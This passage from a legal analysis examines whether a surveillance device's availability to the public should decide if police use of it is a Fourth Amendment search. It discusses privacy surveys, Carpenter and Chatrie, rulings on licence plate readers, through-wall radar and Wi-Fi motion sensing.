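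These ranks do not follow availability. Flashlights and binoculars are both cheap and common, yet they are 30 places apart, and the helicopter, which hardly anyone owns, ranks between them. The comparison is rough because the scenarios also differ in what the officer was looking at, and watching a person may feel worse than lighting an alley. Participants also rated how intrusive each kind of observation was, not how likely they thought it was. Still, if people cared mainly about whether the public had the equipment, the binoculars should have ranked much lower.

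Kugler and Strahilevitz, in *The Myth of Fourth Amendment Circularity* (2017), tested whether people's expectations of privacy follow the law. Many judges and scholars have worried that they do, which would make the *Katz* test circular, because courts would be relying on expectations that earlier rulings had created. The researchers used *Riley v. California* (2014), in which the Supreme Court unanimously held that police generally need a warrant to search the phone of someone they have arrested. This case is unrelated to the earlier *Riley*, which involved a helicopter. The 2014 ruling surprised many observers and led the evening news on two national networks.

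Kugler and Strahilevitz surveyed a new sample of American adults about two weeks before the decision, one week after it, and again one and two years later. They described an arrest and asked about eight ways of searching a phone and eight physical searches. For each, participants said whether the arrested person would reasonably expect police to do it, and whether police could do it without a warrant. The researchers also asked whether various kinds of surveillance would violate people's reasonable expectations of privacy. On the five-point scales below, higher numbers mean people expected more privacy.

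| Measure | June 2014 | July 2014 | Mid-2015 | Mid-2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People surveyed | 700 | 751 | 1,399 | 1,294 |
| Phone searches on arrest (1 to 5) | 2.79 | 3.00 | 2.74 | 2.78 |
| Share of phone searches thought to need a warrant | 66% | 72% | 66% | 65% |
| Tracking a car by GPS (1 to 5) | 3.53 | 3.54 | 3.56 | 3.50 |
| Switching on a laptop's webcam remotely (1 to 5) | 4.03 | 4.02 | 3.87 | 3.75 |
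| Facial recognition at a sports event (1 to 5) | 2.67 | 2.69 | 2.56 | 2.47 |

After the decision, only the 40 percent of respondents who said they had heard of it expected slightly more privacy in their phones. A year later, the increase had disappeared. Answers about physical searches did not change significantly at any point. Kugler and Strahilevitz conclude that circularity appears to be a myth, at least over the longer term.

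The study is good evidence that one famous ruling did not change expectations for long, but weaker evidence about erosion. *Riley* gave people more protection, and the researchers note that a ruling for the police would have been a stronger test. Two years is also short compared with the time thermal cameras have taken to spread. And the study examined the effect of a court decision, not of a new product that people see in shops and use at home.

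Kugler and Strahilevitz also found that expectations of privacy fell between 2014 and 2016, by at most about a quarter of a point, for remotely activated webcams, facial recognition, and emails held by internet providers. They point out that *Riley* cannot explain this, since the answers moved in the wrong direction and at the wrong time. People may have been getting used to the technology, or they may have read more news about hacking and government surveillance. The survey did not ask which devices people owned, so it cannot separate these explanations.

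The webcam result fits the availability test particularly badly. Webcams were ordinary equipment on laptops by 2014, yet secretly switching one on drew the highest expectation of privacy of any kind of surveillance in this part of the survey, even after the decline. People evidently distinguished between owning a camera and having the police watch them through it.

Surveys of general attitudes do not clearly show that people who grow up with new technology stop caring about privacy. Kozinski and Nguyen cite a 2010 survey by researchers at Berkeley and Penn in which about 90 percent of people under 35 wanted a law requiring websites and advertisers to delete stored information about them. Most participants said they were more concerned about privacy than they had been five years earlier. In a footnote, though, Kozinski and Nguyen mention a Pew study from the same year that found less concern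 about the personal information available online.

Survey answers about privacy depend heavily on how the question is worded. Blumenthal, Adya and Mogle (2009), in *The Multiple Dimensions of Privacy*, criticised earlier research for relying on vague assumptions about what people mean by "privacy". Someone may predict that police will scan houses and also believe that the police have no right to, and a question about "expectations" can measure either opinion. Information given during a survey can also change the answers. At the end of their survey, Kugler and Strahilevitz told participants about the *Riley* decision and repeated the phone questions. Among people who had not heard of the decision before, the share of phone searches thought to need a warrant rose from 67 to 84 percent.

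Scott-Hayward and Fradella (2025), who think empirical research on privacy expectations could improve legal reasoning, found that few courts have so far embraced such research, including surveys. Judges who rely on claims about what people expect, as Burger did in *Ciraolo*, would do better to look at this evidence than to guess. A court could learn from a good survey whether people know what a thermal camera reveals, whether they have ever pointed one at a neighbour's house, and whether they expect the police to do so.

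It could not show the court how much privacy people ought to have. If most Americans one day expected police to scan their walls, that might only be because police had been doing it for years, as in Amsterdam's example of the announcement on national television. A majority's indifference should not settle the matter for everyone else either, since the Fourth Amendment also protects people who care more about their privacy than their neighbours do.

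## Does public availability still matter after Carpenter and Chatrie?

Police use thermal imagers and zoom lenses to observe a place. Since 2018, much of the new law on what counts as a search has come from a separate line of Supreme Court cases about tools that track a person from place to place. In those cases, the Justices mostly asked how much of a person's life the resulting record revealed, and paid little attention to whether the public owned the tracking technology.

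### From beepers to phone towers

In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), officers hid a radio beeper in a drum of chloroform and used its signal to help follow a car from Minnesota to Wisconsin. The Court found no search, because a car on public roads is in plain view. Justice Rehnquist wrote that police could add to their natural senses "such enhancement as science and technology afforded them in this case". He did not discuss whether anyone outside the police used beepers. Knotts had warned that a ruling against him would allow constant surveillance of any citizen. Rehnquist answered that "different constitutional principles" might apply if police adopted such dragnet practices.

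A year later, in *United States v. Karo* (1984), the Court held that monitoring a beeper inside a private house was a search, because the signal could show whether a particular object or person was there at a particular time. Beepers were presumably about as common in 1984 as in 1983. The results differed because the signal in the 1983 case revealed a journey that anyone could have watched, while the signal in *Karo* revealed something about the inside of a home.

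In *United States v. Jones* (2012), police attached a GPS tracker to a Jeep and recorded its movements for 28 days. Five Justices, in two concurring opinions, thought such tracking invaded a reasonable expectation of privacy even though the Jeep was in public. Justice Alito reasoned that before the computer age, following a suspect for a long time was "difficult and costly and therefore rarely undertaken", so people could expect the police not to do it. The availability test would have favoured the government, because by 2012 many drivers had GPS in their phones or on their dashboards, and anyone could buy a tracker. Alito acknowledged that such technology had become popular and that many people might accept some loss of privacy in exchange for convenience or security, but he still concluded that a month of tracking was a search.

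The Court extended this reasoning to a company's records in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Officers investigating robberies of Radio Shack shops ordered a phone company to hand over a week of records showing which towers Timothy Carpenter's phone had connected to. The records logged his position about 101 times a day, each time placing him within an area of one-eighth to four square miles. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for five Justices, held that obtaining seven days of these records was a search. As the Court summarised his reasons in *Chatrie*, people carry their phones almost everywhere, including into homes and doctors' offices, and police can use the records to look back cheaply at anyone's movements, even those of people nobody suspected at the time.

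An availability test would probably have given the same result in *Carpenter*, since an ordinary person cannot order a phone company to hand over another person's records. But Roberts did not rely on availability, and it does not explain *Jones*, where anybody could have bought similar equipment. The privacy reasoning in both cases compares the new method with what police could do before they had it. Like Scalia's word "previously" in *Kyllo*, this comparison gives the same answer even after stores start selling the device.

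### What did *Carpenter* leave to ordinary cameras?

Roberts described *Carpenter* as a narrow decision that did not "call into question conventional surveillance techniques and tools, such as security cameras". This is the opinion's best support for the view that ordinary equipment still deserves special treatment. Burger also used the word "conventional" for the mapping camera in *Dow Chemical*.

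In that sentence, Roberts left the earlier law on conventional tools as it was, including the uncertainties in *Dow Chemical* and *Kyllo*. He did not say that using such a tool is never a search. He also did not explain what makes a tool conventional. A tool might be conventional because police have used it for decades or because the public has it too, and both were true of security cameras in 2018. Public ownership alone can hardly be enough, because it would make the tracker in *Jones* conventional as well.

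*Carpenter*'s reservation for conventional surveillance tools leaves room for rulings such as *Tuggle*, in which the Seventh Circuit allowed 18 months of pole-camera footage. It is less helpful when hundreds of cameras feed one searchable database, because each camera may be conventional while the database is not. The Supreme Court majority in *Chatrie* neither repeated the reservation nor withdrew it.

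### The credit union robbery in *Chatrie*

On the afternoon of 20 May 2019, a gunman robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. Witnesses and security footage showed that he had approached from the corner of a neighbouring church, apparently talking on a mobile phone, but police could find out nothing more. They obtained a geofence warrant, which orders a company to hand over data about the phones inside a virtual boundary at a particular time. This one covered phones within 150 metres of the credit union and was directed to Google, whose Location History service recorded a phone's position about every two minutes, to within about 20 metres.

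Google first gave police data, without names, for 19 users who were inside the circle during the hour around the robbery. Police chose nine of them and received two hours of their movements, including those outside the circle. They then asked for the names of three users, one of whom was Okello Chatrie. His phone had entered the circle about ten minutes before the robbery and headed towards a residential area right after it.

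A panel of the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Virginia, Maryland and nearby states, found no search. The full court then divided seven to seven on that question. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court held, six to three, that police had conducted a search. Justice Kagan wrote the majority opinion, joined by Roberts, Sotomayor, Kavanaugh and Jackson. Justice Gorsuch agreed with the result but reached it by treating the data as Chatrie's property. Justices Alito, Thomas and Barrett dissented. Alito and Barrett argued that there was no search, while Thomas joined only the part of Alito's opinion which argued that the Court should not have decided the question.

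Kagan thought Location History was more revealing than the records in *Carpenter*. It typically logged a phone's location 720 times a day, compared with 101 in *Carpenter*, and could estimate which floor of a building the phone was on. Police could use it to reconstruct past movements around any place they chose, including a crime scene, a protest march or a private home. It was also more personal, because users consulted and edited it like a diary, while most people do not know that their phone company keeps tower records.

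The government argued that two hours of data was too little to count. Kagan replied that even a short record can show a visit to a psychiatrist, a defence lawyer or a political rally, and that officers were choosing their two hours from a database of everything. Gorsuch asked why following Chatrie digitally for an hour or two should be a search when tailing him in person for that long would not be. His question is a good one if the comparison is with a single officer and a known suspect, but here police had no suspect to tail, and no officer could have gone back after the robbery to follow everyone who had been nearby.

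The Court sent the question of whether the warrant was valid back to the Fourth Circuit, which may also reconsider whether the good-faith exception allows the evidence. Justice Jackson, joined by Justice Sotomayor, would have held that the second and third stages were unconstitutional because police, not a magistrate, chose whose data to examine. Officers first asked for further data on all 19 users and narrowed the list only because Google insisted. On remand, a former federal magistrate judge and a group of law professors have urged the Fourth Circuit to find the warrant too broad, according to Law360's *Ex-Judge, Law Profs Urge 4th Circ. To Limit Digital Warrants*.

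The ruling may affect few future cases about Location History itself. In July 2025 Google began storing the data on users' devices, and it told the Court that it can no longer answer warrants of this kind. Alito therefore called the procedure obsolete. But Kagan's reasoning covers location records from mobile phones generally, and her discussion of how to count users is relevant to the availability test.

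### Counting the people who use a service

The government's second argument relied on the third-party doctrine. It said that carrying a phone might be unavoidable, but turning on Location History was a choice, and only about a third of Google's account holders had made it. In the government's view, those users had voluntarily exposed their movements to Google and accepted the risk that Google would pass the information on.

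Kagan answered first that users had not known what they were choosing. Google asked them repeatedly to turn the service on, and often warned that their devices would not "work correctly" without it. Google did not tell them in the prompt how often it would record their location, how precisely, or that the government might obtain the data. She also doubted the government's figure, which seemed to include account holders in countries such as China, where collecting Location History is illegal.

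Kagan then rejected counting users. The share of account holders who used the service, whether one-third or two-thirds, was not "the most apt measure" of whether the people who signed up had knowingly taken a risk. The government's lawyer had said that the case would be "much closer" if the share were 80 percent. Kagan listed the questions that would follow from this approach and concluded that it was "on the wrong track".

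The government was counting the users of a service that gathers information about them, while a court applying *Kyllo* would count the people who own a device that gathers information about somebody else. Popularity also increases constitutional protection on the government's theory in *Chatrie*, because people can hardly avoid using a popular service, but reduces it under the availability test, because police may freely use a popular device. Even so, most of Kagan's questions apply to devices with little change.

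| Kagan's question about a phone service | The same question about a police device |
|---|---|
| What percentage of people must use the service? | What percentage of households must own a thermal camera? |
| Do users lose protection if it becomes less popular? | Do residents lose protection if the camera becomes more popular? |
| What if it is common only in one age group? | What if night-vision goggles are common only among hunters? |
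| Do other companies' similar services count? | Do infrared thermometers count as thermal cameras? |
| How can users and police know the answer in advance? | How can residents and police know the answer in advance? |

The second question is more serious for devices than for services, because a phone feature can lose popularity while surveillance devices usually spread.

Kagan's objection arguably should not carry over to public availability. The government counted Google's users to show that Chatrie had made a free choice, but other people's decisions are poor evidence of that. A court counts thermal cameras to determine what a resident should expect others to observe, and other people's behaviour is plainly relevant to that question. That gave Justice O'Connor a sound reason to ask in *Florida v. Riley* how often the public flew at 400 feet.

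This argument works only if the court counts people who use the device the way the police did. Sales of thermal cameras don't establish that neighbours scan each other's bedrooms, just as Google's user totals didn't establish what Chatrie had knowingly accepted. The resident's claim is also stronger than Chatrie's in one respect, because Chatrie had turned the service on, while a resident has no part in a stranger's decision to buy a camera.

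Kagan treated popularity as relevant. She noted that 91 percent of Americans own a smartphone, up from 56 percent in 2013, and she relied on *Carpenter*'s description of phones as indispensable to modern life. A critic could fairly object that she counted phone owners but refused to count users of a particular app. Her answer was that people carry smartphones to use the apps, so it makes no sense to protect the phone but examine its features one at a time.

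Her passage about counting users is part of the reasoning that led to the result, so it carries more weight than Burger's dictum about satellites. But it concerns the third-party doctrine, not sense enhancement. A defendant in a thermal camera case can cite it as a good reason to avoid sales thresholds, but *Chatrie* would not require the judge to agree.

### *Kyllo* without general public use

Kagan relied on *Kyllo* in *Chatrie* but never mentioned general public use. She cited it for Scalia's aim of preserving the privacy from government that existed when the Fourth Amendment was adopted, and as a case in which the Court rejected a "mechanical interpretation" of the Amendment. She also used Scalia's example of the officer who sees only a rug to explain why obtaining two hours of location data is as much a search as obtaining seven days' worth. She thus extended one of *Kyllo*'s most protective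 passages, which concerned the inside of a home, to data that records many movements outside any home.

This omission does not mean the Court has abandoned the public-use condition. Police in *Chatrie* obtained records from a company rather than using a sensor, so the Court had no device to classify. Judges also routinely describe only the part of a precedent they need. But Kagan's account of *Kyllo* makes it easier for a later court to treat general public use as a minor consideration, as Scalia's footnote 6 already allowed.

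### Prevalence in the dissents

Alito's dissent contains the clearest statement in *Chatrie* that prevalence can matter. He wrote that in deciding whether police need a warrant to use a technology, the Court has considered the technology's "capabilities, prevalence, costliness, conspicuousness, intrusiveness, precision, accuracy, security, and comprehensiveness". He cited, among other cases, the pages of *Kyllo* where Scalia first mentioned general public use.

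That list is weak support for the availability test. Alito did not rank the nine considerations. He gave the list mainly to show that the law varies from one technology to the next, which he thought made an outdated Google procedure a poor subject for a general ruling. In two of the cases he cited, on DNA samples from arrested people and breath tests for drivers, the question was whether a search was reasonable, not whether there had been one. Only Thomas joined this part of the opinion.

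Alito also complained that under the majority's approach police need a warrant "regardless of how widespread a technology is", meaning the technology that the watched person uses. He read *Carpenter* as protecting phone-tower records partly because nearly everyone has a phone and cannot avoid creating such records, whereas most Google account holders manage without Location History. Prevalence is therefore a reason for more protection in this passage, while in *Kyllo* it was a possible reason for less. No other Justice joined the passage, though Barrett joined an earlier section in which Alito called the low number of users "strong evidence" that people can live without the service.

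Alito had a better objection to the majority's alternative. If the test is how much a record reveals, he asked, do police need a warrant for a person's Amazon purchases, Google searches or Venmo payments? Bank records can show which church a person donates to and whether they have seen a psychiatrist, yet police need no warrant for them under *United States v. Miller*. Kagan gave police a clear rule for phone-location data but did not say how far her reasoning goes. So a court that drops the availability test because it is too uncertain may find that a test of how much records reveal is uncertain too.

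In her own one-paragraph dissent, Barrett accepted *Carpenter* but did not think the Fourth Amendment protected Chatrie's data, because it concerned "his public movements" and he had chosen to give it to Google. She did not mention how common any technology was. It is not clear whether she would find either reason sufficient alone. This matters for cameras on public roads, because drivers move in public but do not volunteer anything to the company that photographs them, and the law requires them to display a number plate.

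Kagan distinguished *Knotts* partly because the beeper had followed a car only on public streets, while Location History follows people indoors. Police who use a system that records only cars on public roads can therefore argue that *Knotts* still applies. Drivers can answer that five Justices in *Jones* found a privacy interest in long-term tracking on public roads.

### Photographing Baltimore every second

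The most important appeals court decision on this kind of tracking is *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021), in which the Fourth Circuit applied *Carpenter* to aerial photography before *Chatrie* was decided. In 2020 a private company working for the Baltimore police flew planes over the city in daylight and photographed about 90 percent of it every second. The company kept the images for 45 days. A person or a car appeared as little more than a dot, but analysts could follow a dot from the scene of a shooting to a house and use ground cameras to help identify the person.

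The full court held, eight to seven, that police conducted a search when they used the images. Chief Judge Gregory reasoned that police could use them to reconstruct the whole of people's movements, even though the planes could not take pictures at night or indoors and lost track of people who entered buildings. He thought this went well beyond what people expect from security cameras or an officer who follows them for a while. Judge Wilkinson, dissenting, wanted courts to give cities more room to experiment.

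Most of the facts that helped the government in *Dow Chemical* were also present in the Baltimore case. A private firm took the pictures from lawful airspace, they showed no faces, and anyone with enough money could in principle have hired a plane and a camera. The police still lost because of what they could learn from weeks of pictures. The photographs of Dow's plant were much sharper, but they recorded one site on one afternoon and did not track anyone's movements.

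### Plate readers in Norfolk

A plate reader is a camera system that reads vehicle number plates automatically and stores each sighting in a searchable database. Many American police forces use a system sold by Flock Safety and can search one another's cameras. Sanders (2026) reports in *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split* that Texas officers searched 83,000 cameras nationwide in May 2025 for a woman they believed had given herself an abortion. The sheriff said her family feared for her life.

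Orin Kerr, in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Automated License Plate Readers, the Mosaic Theory, and the Fourth Amendment*, discussed what he believed was the first appellate ruling on plate-reader databases, *Commonwealth v. McCarthy* (2020) in Massachusetts. That court accepted the mosaic theory, under which many individually lawful observations can together amount to a search, but it allowed the evidence because police had used only four cameras, on two bridges to Cape Cod. Later judges have mostly ruled for the police too, though in *United States v. Sturdivant*, Judge Calabrese of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio called the issue "close and difficult" before he admitted plate-reader evidence in a case about a series of robberies.

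In *Schmidt v. City of Norfolk* (2026), two drivers, Lee Schmidt and Crystal Arrington, challenged the entire network of police license plate cameras in Norfolk, Virginia. Judge Davis of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia described 176 cameras at 75 locations in a city of 66 square miles. They photographed nearly every vehicle that passed in one direction, day and night. The system used artificial intelligence to read the plates and recorded each vehicle's make, colour and features such as roof racks. In four and a half months of early 2025, it photographed Schmidt's car about 475 times and Arrington's about 325 times, though police had never looked up either driver.

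Davis held that the two drivers could sue over the photographs even though nobody had searched for their plates, but he ruled for the city on 27 January 2026. He accepted that a network of plate readers could at some point become so intrusive that using it without a warrant would be unconstitutional, but wrote that in Norfolk that point was "not today". Smalley (2026), in *Oklahoma judge's Flock ruling shows the power of Supreme Court's digital evidence*, summarises the ruling as finding that the cameras did not capture the whole of anyone's movements, because they recorded cars only at fixed places on public roads and did not follow drivers constantly. The Institute for Justice (2026), which represents the drivers, announced an appeal the day of the ruling. The appeal will go to the Fourth Circuit, which decided the Baltimore case.

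Davis noted that several other federal judges had also warned against extending their rulings automatically, because the balance could change as cameras multiply and improve. Their warning is almost the reverse of the availability test, because each plate reader police add gives them a fuller record of where people go and so makes their surveillance more likely to count as a search.

### Oklahoma and Alabama

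The first important plate-reader ruling against police after *Chatrie* came on 1 October 2026. In May, Freddie Alaniz, a sheriff's deputy in Tulsa County, Oklahoma, was parked beside a highway when a Mazda with a California plate went by. He followed it and looked up the plate in Flock's database. According to Reason's *Judge says warrantless Flock search violated driver's Fourth Amendment rights* (2026), he entered "traffic violation" and "investigation" as his reasons, although he knew only that the plate was Californian. The search returned more than 50 sightings in several states over a month.

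Alaniz stopped the driver, Melisa Kyle, for a minor traffic violation and gave her a warning. According to *US judge rules a police Flock search was unconstitutional mass surveillance* (Constantin, 2026), he then told her that short trips to California usually meant drug trafficking. She refused to let him search the car, so he held her until a police dog arrived, and officers found methamphetamine. Judge Sara Hill ruled that both the longer stop and the Flock search were unconstitutional, and suppressed the evidence. Because the longer stop was a separate violation, an appeals court might be able to uphold the suppression without ruling on plate readers.

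Hill cited *Chatrie* repeatedly. She answered the argument that Kyle had been driving in public by saying that mobile phones also move around in public. She called the system "indiscriminate mass surveillance" because it records every passing vehicle, not just suspects' vehicles. She added that a friend might mention having seen you drive past a shop last week, but nobody expects a friend, let alone a stranger or the police, to produce a 30-day log of their journeys with photographs.

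Other federal judges disagree. In September, Judge Virginia Phillips in California had held that looking up a plate in Flock's database is not a search, Reason reports, and three other federal courts in Oklahoma had rejected similar challenges. In November, Judge Bill Lewis in Alabama refused to suppress plate-reader evidence against a man accused of taking a minor across state lines for sex. He found Hill's reasoning unpersuasive and cited the rule from *Knotts* that drivers on public roads have no reasonable expectation of privacy in their movements. He reasoned that the database gave only a "snapshot of the suspect's location at a discrete time" and that a driver must "actively pass by" a camera before it records anything, Sanders reports.

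Lewis's second point would be stronger if drivers could easily choose another route. But when the Norfolk police decided where to put the cameras, they considered how easily a criminal could avoid them, and they placed some at the main roads into and out of the city. Lewis's first point is stronger, because a snapshot of a car at a junction reveals much less than a phone that reports its position every two minutes. Hill herself accepted that plate readers are less detailed than phone records.

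| Case | Type of record | How often it logged the person | Did the court find a search? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Carpenter* (2018) | Phone towers | About 101 times a day | Yes |
| *Chatrie* (2026) | Google Location History | About 720 times a day | Yes |
| *United States v. Martin* (2024), Virginia | Plate reader | 3 times in 30 days | No |
| *Schmidt v. City of Norfolk* (2026) | Plate reader | 2 to 3 times a day | No |
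| Melisa Kyle's case (2026), Oklahoma | Plate reader | More than 50 times in a month | Yes |

The number of sightings does not explain why the judges disagreed. Norfolk's cameras photographed Schmidt and Arrington somewhat more often than cameras recorded Kyle, yet only Kyle won. Her sightings covered several states instead of one city, and a deputy had actually looked her up for no good reason. The dates of the rulings may matter more. Davis ruled five months before *Chatrie*, when the government could still argue that a partial or short record was too little to count. But Lewis ruled after *Chatrie* and still sided with the police, so *Chatrie* has not settled the question for public roads.

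### Would it matter that anyone can buy a plate reader?

According to the Brennan Center's *Automatic License Plate Readers*, individuals and neighbourhood associations buy plate readers for security, keep their own lists of plates to watch for, and may share what they collect with police. Government lawyers could therefore argue that plate readers are in general public use, as Judge Flaum reasoned about cameras in *Tuggle*.

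Public availability does not seem to have been the reason for any of the 2026 rulings. Davis asked how completely the cameras captured people's movements. Lewis relied on public roads and the small amount of information in each sighting, and Hill relied on the size and reach of the database. Published accounts of Hill's and Lewis's orders do not mention either judge relying on the cameras being common or on sale to the public.

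Hill's comparison with a friend resembles the most defensible version of the availability test, which depends on what private people actually do. That version is close to the reasoning in *Bond v. United States*, where passengers expected others to move their bags but not to squeeze them. Under it, Kyle had a good case no matter how many plate readers Flock had sold, because a neighbour with a camera at the end of the street still could not say where she had been for a month.

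In the Norfolk case, police also had access to 43 privately owned Flock cameras. Under the availability test, those cameras would help the city because they show that private buyers use the same equipment. But they also add to what police can learn about where people go, which helps the drivers under the reasoning of *Carpenter*.

The argument from private sales also depends on treating the camera and the database as one device. A homeowners' association that buys a plate reader gets a record of the cars that pass its own gate, not the search across several states that Alaniz had. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia explained that nobody can use the Norfolk police department's system without a username and password, and that law enforcement agencies decide which of their staff may have them. Whether the public in Norfolk has the relevant technology therefore depends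 on whether that technology is the camera, which the public has, or the searchable record of a month's travel, which it does not.

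## Which modern sensors could police use without a warrant under this test?

*Kyllo* mentioned general public use in a case about a home, whereas plate readers record cars on public roads. Handheld radar, Wi-Fi signals, drones and commercial satellites can gather information about a house or its garden from outside. Federal rules keep some of this equipment from private buyers, but most American homes have a Wi-Fi router. This section assumes that the police operate from a lawful position and have neither a warrant nor an emergency.

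### Radar that detects breathing

A through-wall radar sends radio waves through a wall and picks up the echoes from whatever is behind it. A moving object slightly changes the frequency of the returning wave, much as the pitch of a car's engine drops when it passes. This Doppler effect lets the radar detect a chest rising and falling. Some radars also time the echo to work out how far away the person is. *Through the Wall Sensors for Law Enforcement*, Huffman and Ericson's 2012 market survey for the Department of Justice, explains that lower frequencies penetrate walls better but make small movements harder to detect, and that a continuous sheet of metal blocks the signal completely.

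The cheaper devices reveal little more than someone's presence. The pocket radar in Lumenier's *SpecOps Group Cyclops ID Life Detection System*, listed at $3,500 in 2026, uses coloured lights to show movement or breathing up to 25 feet behind drywall. According to Police Magazine's *First Look* (2023), a $15,000 radar called the Detex Pro shows how many people are in a room and where they are. Officers lean it against the wall and watch on a phone or tablet from up to 300 feet away. The Range-R 2D in Extant Aerospace's *Through-Wall Radars* also plots people's positions. Tempest sells a rescue radar for $40,792 (*SCAN Radar Sensor and Accessories in Hardcase*) and advertises that it can detect a chest movement of 5 millimetres behind 50 centimetres of reinforced concrete.

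These are mostly sellers' descriptions, but the Department of Homeland Security has tested one such radar, DePLife, from the company that makes the Detex Pro. The department reports in Police1's *What if law enforcement could 'see' through walls?* that the radar detected three people at once behind a test wall in October 2022, including one who was lying down. It worked better through interior walls than exterior ones, and the department still wanted more consistent results. MIT Lincoln Laboratory reports that several city and county agencies have since bought the device and that the FBI was buying it.

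### The radar in *Denson*

Gorsuch (2014) wrote about such a radar in *United States v. Denson*, when he was a judge on the Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Kansas. Steven Denson had served time for armed robbery and then stopped reporting to his probation officer. Officers with an arrest warrant traced him through a utility account to a house in Wichita. Before they went in, they used a handheld radar that could detect "human breathing and movement within", and it registered someone's presence. They found Denson inside, along with guns that his conviction barred him from possessing.

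An arrest warrant lets officers enter a suspect's home if they have reason to believe the suspect is there. Gorsuch held that the officers had reason to believe Denson was home even without the radar. Denson had recently opened the utility account, had no reported earnings and was in hiding. It was about 8:30 on a weekday morning, and the electricity meter was spinning unusually fast. Denson accepted that the officers had learned all this independently of the radar, so the court left open whether using the radar was lawful.

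Gorsuch nevertheless wrote that the warrantless use of "such a powerful tool" to search inside homes posed "grave Fourth Amendment questions". He cited *Kyllo*, but did not discuss whether the public owned such radars or could buy them. His remark is dictum, like Burger's about satellites, and leaves the constitutional question open, but it suggests he was concerned about what the device could do rather than how many people had one.

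The radar also complicated the government's case because it had detected only one person in the house. After arresting Denson, officers checked the house for anyone else who might attack them, which the law allows if they have good reason to fear such a person. Gorsuch reasoned that police who benefit from a questionable radar search must also accept results that hurt their case, so a scan that ruled out hidden people could make the check unlawful. He upheld the check because the record did not show how far into the house the radar could reach or whether it could distinguish one person from several. A court applying the availability test would need similar technical evidence to decide which other products count as the same kind of device.

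### Who may use a wall radar?

In 2015 PBS, citing *USA Today*, reported that the manufacturer had sold nearly 200 units of an earlier Range-R to law enforcement agencies for $6,000 each. The thermal imagers in *Kyllo* were far more numerous, so if they were not in general public use, the Range-R surely was not.

Federal radio rules reinforce this. Many wall radars are ultra-wideband devices, which spread their signal over a very wide range of frequencies. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Technical requirements for through-wall imaging systems* allows only police, rescue and fire organisations under state or local authority to operate ultra-wideband wall radars in the frequency bands it covers. Each device must carry a label warning anyone else not to use it. Huffman and Ericson note that federal agencies come under a separate regulator.

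Under the availability test, this restriction helps residents, because a device that private people may not operate can hardly be in general public use. But most of the rule sets technical limits on radio emissions. If the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio equipment, opened these radars to private users because they no longer caused interference, it could weaken residents' constitutional protection without having considered their privacy.

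The restriction does not cover every device that senses through a wall. The Cyclops operates at 24.125 gigahertz, above the bands in the rule, and Lumenier's product page lists a price and no limit on who can buy it. Other radio rules may still apply. Huffman and Ericson also found a home alarm called the Rex-Plus, which cost about $100 in 2012 and used radio waves to detect people approaching on the other side of a wall. They thought it unsuitable for most police work. A prosecutor could argue that the Rex-Plus had already made through-wall sensing available to the public, but its owners used it to detect people outside their own homes, not inside someone else's.

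### How Wi-Fi detects a person

A Wi-Fi router constantly exchanges radio signals with nearby devices. A person who walks between them absorbs and reflects part of the signal, which changes what arrives. Todt, Morsbach and Strufe (2025), in *BFId*, explain that even a change in signal strength can reveal that someone is present. More detailed measurements record how each of many frequencies changes in strength and timing. Other researchers have used these measurements to recognise activities, count people and estimate breathing rates.

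Collecting the detailed measurements requires special firmware that works only on certain hardware. But Wi-Fi 5 introduced a feature that lets a router aim its signal at a phone or laptop. For this to work, the device sends the router a compressed report on how the signal is arriving. The report is unencrypted, so anyone within range can read it with ordinary equipment.

Todt and his colleagues recorded 197 volunteers walking in different styles and trained a neural network to recognise them. It identified people from the unencrypted reports with 99.5 percent accuracy. Only one of the earlier systems they compared had tried to distinguish more than 50 people. But the network had learned from recordings of the same volunteers, so police outside a house would first need a recording of the suspect. A court would also need evidence that the method worked in a furnished home with several people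 in it.

*WhoFi* (2025) addresses the related task of recognising the same person again from Wi-Fi measurements. It uses a public dataset because earlier studies often relied on private ones, which makes their results hard to repeat or compare. Such a system might show that a visitor had returned without revealing who the visitor was.

Commercial products make much simpler inferences. On 18 August 2026, Comcast began rolling out WiFi Motion to tens of millions of home routers, according to The Next Web's *Comcast is turning tens of millions of routers into motion detectors*. Customers with a recent router can turn it on for free and be alerted when something disturbs the signal between the router and a stationary device such as a speaker. Comcast says the service cannot identify people. A Wi-Fi sensing standard was ratified in 2025, and chipmakers including Qualcomm are building the technology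 into newer chips.

Customers may already be detecting their neighbours by accident. Xfinity, Comcast's internet brand, tells customers that at high sensitivity the system may notice the wave of a hand. It recommends lower settings for people who share walls with neighbours, particularly if the sensing devices are near those walls. The stated purpose is to avoid irrelevant alerts, but the advice suggests that the system can pick up movement next door.

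### A police receiver outside the house

If police used their own receiver to learn who was moving around inside a house, that use would meet most of *Kyllo*'s conditions for a search. The government could argue that residents broadcast the Wi-Fi signals themselves, but the *Kyllo* majority rejected much the same argument about escaping heat. Residents also have less reason to know what the signals reveal than what heat does, since few people realise that a laptop's report to its router can show how someone walks.

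Whether the technology meets the remaining condition, general public use, depends on how a court describes it. Nearly everyone has a Wi-Fi receiver. Far fewer people have motion-sensing software, and software that identifies people by their walk is still mainly a research tool. If a judge described the device as broadly as Judge Flaum described cameras in *Tuggle*, it would count as a Wi-Fi receiver and so be in general public use. It probably would not qualify under Judge Kanne's approach in *Naperville*, which required routine use of the particular technology.

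Comcast's launch also shows that availability differs from use. Tens of millions of households may have a router that can sense movement, but the feature is off by default, so the number of routers is a poor measure of how many people use it. One critic quoted by The Next Web feared that a future update could switch it on automatically. Wi-Fi sensing could then come into general use very quickly, without anyone buying a device or choosing to use it. If availability were a strict condition, one company's decision could remove constitutional protection from people who were not its customers.

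A narrower count would include only people who use Wi-Fi to monitor someone else's home. Accidental alerts from next door should carry little weight, since Xfinity tells customers how to prevent them. Under this narrower count, police would still need a warrant even if every household used Wi-Fi to monitor its own living room.

### Asking the internet provider

Police could instead ask Comcast for a customer's motion records. They would need no sensor of their own, so it would not matter how many people own one. The dispute would be about the third-party doctrine, as in *Carpenter* and *Chatrie*.

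The Xfinity app keeps a feed of motion events. These records would be less detailed than a research system's results, but they could still indicate when a house was empty or when someone got up at night. They resemble the electricity readings in *Naperville*, but a city utility collected those. Comcast is a private company, so the Fourth Amendment would apply only when the government obtained the records.

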